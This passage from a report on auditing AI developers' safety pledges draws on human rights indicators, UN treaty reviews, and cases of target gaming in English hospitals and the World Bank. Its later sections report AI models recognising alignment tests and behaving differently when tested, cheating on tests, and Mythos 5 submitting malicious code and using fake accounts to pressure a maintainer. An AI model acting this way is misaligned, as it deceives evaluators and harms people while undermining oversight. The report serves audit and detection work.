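This developer has written all the rules it needs, but it has broken at least one of them and cannot show any good results. A total of 41.7 to 75 per cent doesn't reveal any of this. A second developer that met one structural, one process and three outcome indicators, and failed the rest, would score 41.7 per cent with equal weights. It has had good results with few rules, perhaps because its staff are careful or because it has been lucky. The two developers could therefore get the same score, even though the first needs to follow its existing procedures and the second needs to put more of its own in writing.

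When the results are sorted by attribute, all four undisclosed items fall under safeguards and holding back, the two attributes at the core of the promise. The auditor has seen only written rules for these attributes.

A total can also hide a broken pledge. Suppose the developer releases the missing records, and they show that it met three of the four indicators but kept a model in use for 20 days with risks above a threshold, which it had promised not to do. With equal weights, its total would be 8 out of 12, or 66.7 per cent, near the top of its earlier range. Averaging lets good results on other indicators offset such a failure, which a fixed minimum would prevent. The auditor should therefore report any breach of a fixed minimum separately, before the profile and whatever the total.

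### Whether to rank developers

Once every developer has a score, people will want to rank them. OHCHR decided against ranking states. Human rights have many connected parts, and the office doubts that anyone could combine them into a single measure that all countries would accept. More importantly, it regards rights as absolute standards, which would be weakened if states measured themselves against one another. For example, torture violates prisoners' rights even if a government tortures fewer prisoners than its neighbours do. The office prefers to compare a country with its own past, though it accepts comparisons between countries on a few specific matters, such as literacy.

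Some human rights researchers disagree. *Economic and Social Rights Fulfillment Index* (Randolph, Fukuda-Parr and Lawson-Remer, 2009) scores and ranks countries after adjusting for income. The adjustment addresses the complaint that rankings merely reward wealth, but not OHCHR's point about absolute standards.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index ranks nine AI developers using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven independent reviewers read the evidence, which included the companies' answers to a survey, and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains.

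| Company | Score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The index gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table. The C is probably correct, because the other companies' grades fit a rule that a company earns a grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value. A C+ is worth 2.3 on the institute's scale, so by that rule OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04.

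There is a good case for such a ranking. Journalists, customers and legislators can easily understand a letter grade, and few of them would read a table of 37 indicators. Nine companies in the same industry, several of which signed the same pledges, are also easier to compare than states with different histories and incomes. The institute grades companies against absolute standards, so the top company does not automatically get a good mark, and this year's best got only a C+. This partly answers OHCHR's objection. Discretion over weights lets an expert treat one grave failure as more important than several minor successes, which a fixed formula might not do. Readers can also follow a company over time, because 35 of the indicators carried over from the previous edition.

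This discretion makes the scores harder to interpret, however, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed or what weights they used. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful, but it is hard to know whether the gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is large enough to matter.

Even when reviewers choose the weights, the index's structure affects how much each indicator counts. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, an indicator on safety frameworks would count for 4.2 per cent of the overall score and one on information sharing for 1.7 per cent.

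Missing information also affects the ranking. The four companies that did not return the survey took the last four places. They may well deserve them, but the institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to tell from poor practice. Its reviewers differed on how to treat missing information. When they graded the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. A range like the one in the worked audit would have shown this uncertainty.

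The institute's domain grades are more informative than its overall grades because they show where each company does well or badly. Three of the domains roughly match the three kinds of indicator. Safety Frameworks is mainly structural, Risk Assessment covers what companies did, and Current Harms largely covers outcomes, although it relies heavily on test scores.

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Overall |
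|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- | C+ |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F | F |

Meta ranks two places above Alibaba Cloud overall but has a worse grade for current harms. Someone choosing between their models might care more about that grade than about which company has the better framework.

Companies can also misuse rankings. One of the institute's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which a company presents its product as safer than the alternatives although the products hardly differ on the largest risks. For example, a developer could advertise that it ranked first without mentioning that its grade was a C+.

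OHCHR's position is the better starting point for auditing a single pledge. The auditor should publish each developer's profile and compare developers one indicator at a time, as OHCHR allows for states. If readers want an overall order, the auditor can place one developer above another only when their ranges do not overlap. The hypothetical developer's range of 41.7 to 75 per cent would overlap with the scores of most others, so that developer would usually have no definite rank.

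The Future of Life Institute's ranking is instead meant to assess a company's safety practices as a whole. In one edition, Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework but was also criticised for weakening its commitment to pause. Both judgements may be right, since a company can weaken a commitment and still have the best framework in its industry.

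## Gaming the indicators and detecting it

An auditor who publishes indicators and benchmarks also tells developers what to aim for. Some will improve the conduct being measured, but others may find it easier to improve only the reported figures.

### Two observations from the 1970s

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, wrote in the mid-1970s that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The indicator also becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to monitor.

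American police departments illustrated both effects. Officials judged some departments by the share of crimes they solved, and officers could inflate that statistic by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Judging departments this way also corrupted the justice system, because in some places a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he hadn't committed.

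The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about central banks, which had begun to set targets for the money supply. Statistical relationships that had looked dependable were breaking down, and the measures chosen as targets seemed to be the worst affected. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he called this a humorous, throwaway line.

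A statistical regularity may be genuine, but Steele (1999) explained in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that it depends on the institutions that existed when someone collected the data. For example, if the most careful AI developers published the longest safety reports before anyone scored the reports, length was a reasonable sign of care. Once an index awards points for length, any developer can write a long report to earn them.

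### Gaming and its lookalikes

An indicator can improve for several reasons. The table lists four of them for the share of releases that a developer fully tested before launch.

| Explanation | What happened | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest improvement | The developer delayed a launch to finish the tests | Give credit |
| Gaming | The developer relabelled a new model as a minor update, so it left the denominator | Correct the figure and tighten the definition |
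| False reporting | The developer recorded tests that it never ran | Reject the figure and check the developer's other records |
| Poor design | The developer released nothing all year and scored 100 per cent | Mark the indicator "not applicable" |

Gaming and false reporting need different checks. Comparing a figure with the records will expose false reporting, unless someone has altered the records too. It may not expose gaming, because a gamed figure can be arithmetically correct. Poor indicator design involves no misconduct, but it can lead to gaming if a developer notices the flaw and exploits it.

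*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) lists four possible explanations for a met target in public services. All may be well, or managers may have neglected whatever nobody measured, met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or manipulated the data. Someone who sees only the reported figure can't tell which explanation applies.

### Targets in English hospitals

Bevan and Hood studied the annual star ratings that the British government began giving each public health care organisation in England in 2001. Each rating depended on about 50 targets, a few of which counted most. The government published the ratings, and managers of organisations that did badly were more likely to lose their jobs.

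Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. The target for ambulances was to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some ambulance services had managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000, but three years later even the worst managed nearly 70.

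Some of the reported improvement was probably real. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of waiting patients respectively had waited that long. But the rated organisations supplied much of the English data themselves, and the results of outside checks were less favourable.

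| Subject | Official result | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients seen within four hours, 2002/03 | 90 per cent, in 139 of 158 hospital trusts | 69 per cent of surveyed patients said so |
| The same, 2004/05 | 96 per cent | 77 per cent of surveyed patients said so |
| Ambulance response times | A sharp rise in calls reached within eight minutes | A third of ambulance services had "corrected" times to under eight minutes |
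| Hospital waiting lists | Steep falls in long waits | Reporting errors at 19 of 41 trusts, and deliberate misreporting at three |

Patients may misjudge how long they waited, so the survey does not prove that the official figures were false. The survey result also rose by eight points over the two years, which suggests that waits did get shorter even if the official figures were too high.

The ambulance figures are harder to explain innocently. A graph of response times should decline fairly smoothly, since a crew in traffic can't time its arrival to exactly eight minutes. In some services, the graph spiked at eight minutes, which strongly implied that someone had reclassified slightly slower calls.

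Other organisations met the targets without falsifying anything. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them within four hours of entering the building. Hospitals also had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and staff met this target by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

The worst case involved a hospital eye department whose target covered only new patients. The department met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

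Nobody systematically audited the data, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was genuine. In the studies they cited, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed or misreported their results.

### The ranking that the World Bank abandoned

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. According to the bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), the 2019 ranking covered 190 countries and used 41 indicators calculated from about 490,000 data points.

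In the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018*, published in October 2017, China was due to fall from 78th place to 85th. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers hired by the Bank to investigate, reported in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* that Chinese officials had complained about the ranking and that the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with member countries, including China. Senior managers and their aides asked staff how to improve China's result. They considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's, then using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but rejected both ideas.

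A small group of managers then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and would affect other countries least. They changed three, which raised China's score by nearly a point, and the country stayed in 78th place. Two of the senior officials involved denied parts of this account.

The edition published in 2019 had similar problems. Staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. They also left out three of Azerbaijan's reforms, on the orders of a director who distrusted its government. The correction later moved Azerbaijan from 34th to 28th, according to the Azerbaijani news report *World Bank* (Report.az). A change to the United Arab Emirates' data left its rank at 16th, the Taipei Times (2020) reported.

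In December 2020, the World Bank (2020) published corrections to the report and still planned to issue the next edition. Nine months later, the World Bank (2021) discontinued the report.

Here the people who produced the ranking falsified it, so checks for misconduct in audits of AI developers need to cover those who produce the scores as well as the developers. The Bank also sold governments advice on what the ranking measured, and many employees told the investigators that this created a conflict of interest. An audit firm that advised a developer on improving its score would have the same conflict.

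The case also shows how easily rankings can shift when scores are close. Three altered data points moved a country seven places, and the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the Future of Life Institute's index would be just as easy to reverse.

### How each kind of indicator goes wrong

A developer can score well on structural indicators with policies that don't constrain anyone. A rule may depend on conditions that never occur, or give the final decision to the executives it is meant to restrain. A developer can also get credit for a strict rule and then rewrite it before it takes effect.

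The person scoring a text also has some discretion. One of the three changes to China's data concerned a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so managers could justify giving China more credit for it. An auditor is less tempted to misuse this discretion if the scoring rule for each structural indicator is written in advance, with examples of wording that passes and wording that fails.

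Process indicators reward activity, whether or not it achieves anything. The World Bank required three layers of review for its data, and its internal auditors counted how often staff skipped a layer before circulating the draft report.

| Edition | Required reviews | Not completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,170 | 801 | 36.9% |
| 2019 | 2,211 | 313 | 14.2% |
| 2020 | 2,221 | 1 | 0.05% |

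By this measure, quality control was almost perfect by the 2020 edition, which contained manipulated data for three countries. The manipulation happened after the draft circulated, a stage these figures do not cover. Even a count of the later reviews would have missed much of the manipulation, because five of the nine irregularities in the two editions passed all three layers.

Like the eye department's target, an indicator for AI developers can be gamed if its denominator is too narrow. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. An indicator that counted only submitted models would omit this release, and the developer could still score 100 per cent. If the denominator included all covered releases, the auditor would have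 to find out whether another independent group had tested the model. If one had, the developer would deserve the credit, since a promise of outside testing rarely names the tester.

Outcome indicators reward under-reporting, because the easiest way to lower an incident count is to stop looking for incidents. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital trust, St George's, that twice drew attention to its own failures in heart and lung transplants and then itself suspended the programme. They feared that under targets, such organisations would learn that honesty counts against them and turn to gaming. An auditor can make honesty less damaging to developers by publishing how each incident came to light and giving separate credit for those a developer found and disclosed itself.

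People can also improve an outcome indicator by avoiding difficult cases. There is anecdotal evidence that some surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients after death rates were published. When only about 2 per cent of patients die, one extra death badly damages a surgeon's record for the year. A developer with few incidents is in a similar position, and might keep a model away from the tasks most likely to expose a fault while an auditor is counting incidents.

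Teaching the answers to a test can also inflate its scores, as happened in an American teaching experiment in Texarkana around 1970. The organisers paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved, and an outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the children answers to questions in the final test. A developer can do the same by training a model on a published safety test or on close imitations of it. The model then does well on the test, but its score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This can also happen by accident, since test questions circulate online and end up in training data.

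Benchmarks that rise every year create another incentive, which is to hold back so that the next target is easier to meet. Soviet planners based each factory's next target on its last result, so a sensible director exceeded the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. Developers that renegotiate their targets annually would have the same incentive. An auditor can weaken it by agreeing on targets for several years at once and keeping them unchanged when a developer does better than expected.

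### Points earned without effort

Companies can also gain points without trying to game the indicators. Wang and colleagues used 30 indicators to score companies on the 2023 White House commitments, one of which was whether a company had established or joined a forum for sharing information. All 16 companies received the point because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency had set up.

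Membership is a structural fact and doesn't show that a company shared anything. The researchers had a separate indicator for forums that share information on risks, and they did not award it for membership of the consortium because it was unclear whether such sharing took place there. Only seven companies met this separate indicator. The first indicator adds the same point to every company's score, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

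The four watermarking indicators had a larger effect. They apply to audio and images that a company's models generate, and half of the 16 companies had no models that generate either. These companies still received all four points, on the reasoning that they had not broken the promise.

Palantir, a data analysis company, was one of them. It scored 11 out of 30, or 36.7 per cent. If an auditor marks the four indicators "not applicable" and removes them from both parts of the fraction, the score becomes:

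(11 − 4) / (30 − 4) = 7 / 26 = 26.9%

More than a third of Palantir's points therefore came from a promise that did not apply to it. The correction also puts Palantir below Stability AI, which had the same published score. Stability AI makes image models and had to earn its watermarking points, so its score stays at 36.7 per cent, almost ten points above Palantir's corrected score.

The companies did not choose the scoring rule, so none of this was misconduct. But if an auditor used the rule every year, a company could easily exploit it by joining more forums or signing pledges on subjects unrelated to its business.

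### When a model recognises a test

A test-based indicator depends on the model behaving in the test roughly as it would in use. This is less safe to assume if the model can tell testing from use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure that it is, and may still behave as it would in ordinary use, but an auditor cannot assume this. Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 runs of a test. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.6 per cent. If in 96 per cent of those runs the model considered that it might be in a test, only 20 runs remain in which it did not, and these alone give an upper bound of about 14 per cent. The true rate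 may be far lower, but most of the evidence for that comes from runs that may not represent ordinary use.

It would help to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Anthropic's researchers examined signals inside the model as well as its written reasoning. In 43 per cent of their audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, they found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

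AISI reported that in the most serious case from its July 2026 tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. Newer models behaved better in later experiments, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether this is due to better training or to awareness of being tested. An outcome indicator would show an improvement either way, although only better training would make the public safer.

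A model recognising a test isn't enough reason for auditors to ignore the result. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the incident for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

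When a model recognises that it is being tested, an auditor should therefore count bad behaviour against it but treat good behaviour as only weak evidence in its favour. Each test rate should be reported with the share of runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test, and with separate results for the other runs. Where privacy rules allow, the auditor can also compare the test rate with the rate in a sample of transcripts from real use.

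Models also cheat in tests, which can raise their scores even if they lack the ability the test is meant to measure. AISI uses an automated monitor to detect cheating, but treats the number of attempts detected as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some. Auditors therefore need to read some of the transcripts behind a good score.

### Six checks for an auditor

Bevan and Hood recommend making the rules public but leaving some uncertainty about how the monitor will apply them. For example, drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Similarly, an auditor should publish the indicators, definitions and benchmarks in advance, but not which records it will sample or which test questions it will use. It can release those details afterwards, except for questions it needs to reuse.

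An auditor can begin by comparing the structural, process and outcome indicators. If a developer reports that it fully tested every release, but outsiders keep finding dangerous abilities after launch, the tests may be superficial. A record of no incidents is also suspicious if the company has no system for finding them. A mismatch is only a reason to investigate further, because process and outcome indicators can diverge without gaming, as they did in American heart-attack care.

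The spike in ambulance times suggests checking for results that cluster just on the right side of a threshold. If nothing unusual is happening, narrow bands of equal width on either side of the threshold should hold about the same number of results. In that case, if 14 results fall close to the threshold, the probability that 12 or more are on the favourable side is less than 1 per cent. With only four results, the probability that all are on the favourable side is about 6 per cent.

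A cluster of activity just before a reporting deadline may only mean that staff hurried to meet it. A cluster of safety scores just below a risk limit is harder to explain, and the auditor should ask how often the developer ran each test. Suppose a model's true score is exactly on the limit, so that random variation gives each run an even chance of falling below it. A developer that runs the test four times and reports the best result has a 94 per cent chance of appearing to pass. The indicator should therefore use every run, or a run that the developer named in advance.

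Auditors also need to watch definitions. English ambulance services decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. A World Bank director introduced a new scoring method for one indicator weeks before publication, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. When a developer changes what it counts as a release or an incident, the auditor should publish the results under the old and new definitions together.

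The Bank's records also suggest a simple test for late changes: check whether each has a documented reason. Staff made 112 changes to the data for three editions after the drafts had circulated. Nine lacked a properly documented reason, and employees later reported the same nine as irregular. The test will rarely work this well, particularly once people know they have to write down a reason, but unexplained late changes are a good place to start.

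Unannounced samples are the most direct check for false reporting. The auditor picks entries at random from the developer's test or incident log and traces each one back to the original record. If one entry in 20 is false, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. If only one in 200 is false, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and raising it back to 95 per cent would take a sample of about 600. The spot checks on English waiting lists show that modest checking can uncover a lot of false reporting.

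For test-based indicators, the auditor can keep some questions secret and compare a model's score on them with its score on published questions of similar difficulty. A much higher score on the published questions suggests that the developer fitted the model to them, whether or not it meant to. The secret questions must differ in substance from the published ones, because a model that has learned the published ones may also do well on reworded copies.

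Finally, the auditor should talk to staff, because they may know about misconduct that leaves no trace in the records. The Bank's auditors interviewed 15 members of the *Doing Business* team, of whom nine had felt direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data and eight admitted having done so. Yet the team did not report the irregularities until June 2020, more than two and a half years after the first affected edition came out.

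Machen and colleagues found several reasons for the delay. Staff believed that the orders came from the top of the Bank, and one manager had boasted of contacts in the ethics office. Consultants on short contracts feared losing their jobs and, in some cases, their right to stay in the United States. Many of the rules were unwritten, so employees could not point to one that a manager was breaking. An auditor of AI developers should therefore include contractors, interview staff away from the company's managers, and give them the written definitions to judge instructions against.

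| Check | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between tiers | Low, since the auditor already has the figures | A developer that supplies all the figures can make them agree |
| Jumps near a threshold | Low, if the auditor has the exact values | A developer that reports only "pass" or "fail" leaves nothing to plot |
| Changed definitions | Moderate, because someone must recalculate old results | The developer may not have kept the older records |
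| Unannounced samples | High, in staff time and permanent access to records | The log may omit the event altogether |
| Undisclosed test items | High, because experts must keep writing new ones | Items can leak, and a model may still recognise a test |
| Protected staff testimony | Moderate, mainly for interviews and legal advice | Witnesses may be afraid, mistaken or hostile to the company |

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the six checks had a 5 per cent chance of flagging an honest developer, and the checks were independent, at least one would flag about 26 per cent of honest developers. The auditor should therefore ask the developer about each suspicious result, and call it gaming or false reporting only when the answer and the records support that.

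## Running the review, with lessons from UN treaty bodies

After an auditor has checked the figures for gaming, somebody has to question the developer about them, publish a judgement and check later whether anything changed. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has done this with states since 1987. Much of its procedure would suit AI developers, although states report late and the committee is short of money.

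### One review from start to finish

Governments nominate and elect the committee's 18 members, who serve part time and without a salary. The state under review doesn't choose who examines it. Colombia's review in 2025 followed the usual steps:

1. State report: the government describes what it has done about each right since its last review.
2. List of issues: the committee sends written questions, many of them requests for statistics, and the government replies in writing.
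3. Shadow reports: civil society groups send their own accounts, and a national human rights institution may do the same.
4. Public dialogue: members question a government delegation in open meetings.
5. Concluding observations: members agree in private on the progress they welcome, their concerns and their recommendations, then publish the text.
6. Follow-up: the state reports within about two years on a few urgent recommendations, and the committee grades its progress.

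The last stages before publication are quick. The committee met Colombia's delegation on 10 and 12 September and adopted its findings on 26 September (*Concluding observations* on Colombia, 2025). UN Geneva (2025), the news service of the UN's Geneva office, announced that the findings would be published the following Monday.

The committee had about six hours with Colombia, over two meetings that normally last three hours each. The Covenant has ten articles on particular rights, which leaves an average of at most 36 minutes for each, including the delegation's answers. Members therefore depend on the written stages to find the questions worth asking. A civil society group that knows of a closed clinic or a misleading statistic can tell them before the meeting.

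### Where indicators enter

In its 2008 reporting guidelines, the committee asks each state to identify indicators and national benchmarks for every right, taking OHCHR's tables into account. Figures then appear throughout the list of issues and the dialogue. In the same set of questions, a member may ask about a law (structural), a budget (process) and a poverty rate (outcome) without naming these categories.

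The method usually appears near the end of the concluding observations, as advice to the state. In its 2025 review of the United Kingdom, the committee recommended that the government use OHCHR's guidelines to develop a system for tracking how well it meets its obligations to different groups. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *ICESCR concluding observations 2025, paragraph 68* gives the recommendation and a plain English version. The commission, which monitors human rights in Britain, also runs a public tracker of what the government has done about each recommendation.

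The committee has sent nearly the same paragraph to many other states. It evidently still sees the indicators mainly as something for governments to develop. It writes its own findings in prose and doesn't publish a table of structural, process and outcome results for each right. Riedel's IBSA procedure would have made indicators central, but the committee never made it a regular part of reviews. Treaty bodies have endorsed the three-part method much more often than they have applied it in full.

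### A regional system built on the method

Governments in the Americas went further, making structural, process and outcome indicators the main part of their reports under the Protocol of San Salvador. This 1988 treaty on economic, social and cultural rights requires its parties to report periodically to the Organization of American States (OAS). The OAS approved indicators for health, social security and education in 2012, and for work, trade unions, food, the environment and culture in 2014.

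The designers also sorted the indicators by subject. For each right, a state reports how far its laws and policies incorporate the right, how much money it has committed, and whether its institutions have the capacity to deliver. Further indicators cover equality, access to justice, and public information and participation. States can add "signs of progress", which are qualitative accounts of what a number would not show.

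The resulting grid makes gaps easy to see. If a government leaves out health spending in its poorest provinces, readers may not notice the omission in an essay, but it leaves an empty cell in the grid.

A working group reviews the reports. Its members include government-appointed experts, independent experts and members of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The group compares each state mainly with its own past and doesn't rank countries. The first reports were due in 2014, and several states missed the deadline. Many of the reports it received had gaps, particularly in figures broken down by ethnic group, disability or region, so the group spent part of its reviews recommending better statistics. Fewer than twenty states have joined the protocol, and the United States and Canada have not.

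A first review of AI developers would probably go the same way. Companies would leave many indicators blank because they had never collected the data. The auditor could treat the first year partly as a test of record-keeping, provided that fixed minimums, such as testing every covered release, apply from the start. A short list of indicators would also help. The San Salvador system has hundreds, and a developer that had to complete that many for every pledge would have a ready excuse for reporting late.

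### Whether self-reporting changes conduct

When governments report on their own use of torture, those with the most to hide have the least reason to be honest. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons have studied what happens when governments submit these reports.

Creamer and Simmons's first study, *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (2015), examined the reporting record of parties to the Convention against Torture and the quality and responsiveness of their reports. A government was more likely to report if its neighbours did, if it was committed to human rights, and if it had the institutional capacity. More democratic governments, especially new democracies, wrote better reports.

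In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) found that reporting to the Committee against Torture was associated with less torture and inhumane treatment. They also traced three ways a review could have this effect: civil society groups write shadow reports, the press covers the review, and legislators take up the issues it raises. On this account, even an evasive report can be useful, because it gives domestic critics an official statement to dispute and a date on which to dispute it.

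The later result should be treated with caution because governments decide whether to report. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* finds that committed and capable governments report more, and such governments might have reduced torture anyway. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't remove it when the researcher has no direct measure of a government's intentions.

Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, looked for the mechanisms behind the association across several treaties. They described four: officials absorb the standards they have to discuss, ministries learn and build capacity, domestic groups mobilise, and the committees develop the law. These plausible mechanisms strengthen the case that reporting has an effect, but they don't show how large it is.

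Emilia Powell and Jeffrey Staton were more sceptical. In *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, they thought the record of the previous two decades raised serious doubts about whether the Convention against Torture restrains states. They also criticised the usual practice of studying ratification and compliance separately, because a government may decide both at once. It may join because it already intends to comply, or because it expects that its courts will never hold it to the treaty. They modelled the two choices together, using data on torture and on the effectiveness of courts. Their criticism of studying the choices separately also applies to studies of reporting.

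In *The Domestic Effectiveness of International Human Rights Monitoring in Established Democracies* (2015), Jasper Krommendijk traced how the governments of the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland handled the committees' recommendations. He found that most recommendations had little effect, and that those that did usually had domestic organisations or members of parliament pressing for them.

Both the optimists and the sceptics think domestic pressure plays a large part in any success. AI developers face comparable pressure from journalists, legislators, customers and their own employees. A review is more likely to change a developer's conduct if it gives these people something specific to use, such as a missed deadline or a question the company refused to answer. An audit report that only the developer's board reads would lose most of this benefit.

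### Late reports and shorter sessions

The committee already has more reports than it can handle. In February, 40 were awaiting consideration, including new ones from Thailand, Cameroon and Spain (UN Geneva, 2026). According to UN Geneva's figures, the committee also did less at that session than at the previous one.

| | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 3 weeks | 2½ weeks |
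| States reviewed | 6 | 4 |
| Follow-up reports considered | 2 | 2 |
| Lists of issues adopted | 7 | 4 |

The committee normally meets twice a year. Even if no more reports arrived, it would need five years to clear the 40 reports at February's pace and more than three at September's. Some governments will therefore be reviewed on reports that are several years out of date.

The timetable works only because many states report late. If all 174 parties reported every five years, the committee would receive about 35 reports a year, nearly three times as many as it could review at September's pace. At February's pace, reviewing every party once would take almost 22 years.

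Lack of money is a large part of the problem. According to UN Geneva, the committee reported at the end of the February session that recent sessions had been shortened, planned activities had been cancelled and future sessions were uncertain. It called the situation unsustainable. The UN is short of cash largely because some member states pay their dues late or not in full, so the governments under review can weaken the reviewer without criticising it. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights had already said in its annual report for 2024 that its plan for a predictable review cycle was delayed.

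According to the same annual report, when a state's report is long overdue, the committee can review the state without it, using information from UN agencies and civil society, as it did with Equatorial Guinea in 2012. This prevents a government from avoiding scrutiny by not reporting. The procedure also tends to produce a report quickly, since most governments would rather describe their own record than leave that to their critics.

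### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside reviews of AI developers are more recent, but some already go deeper than a treaty body can. Anthropic periodically publishes a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and invites METR to review parts of it. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages and covers February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

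Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight main claims. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to do harm without being noticed), that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the misalignment it knew about. The company also listed ways it might be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

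In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) asked whether the risk from misalignment really was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They were in the position of a UN treaty body that has read the state's report but has no shadow reports and no inspection to check it against.

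Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A conclusion that depends on limited abilities becomes weaker with each more capable model.

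The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after receiving its comments but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. But readers know about these terms only because METR disclosed them, and a company could use the same terms to suppress a worse verdict.

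### When the reviewer sees more than the public

A second review, with much greater access, followed on 5 November. It concerned AI research and development, where the danger is that models help create their successors faster than anyone can make them safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

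*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private claims about how much AI had sped up its research. Publicly, Anthropic said the speedup was significant but less than a factor of two. In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it concealed how close the estimate was to the limit.

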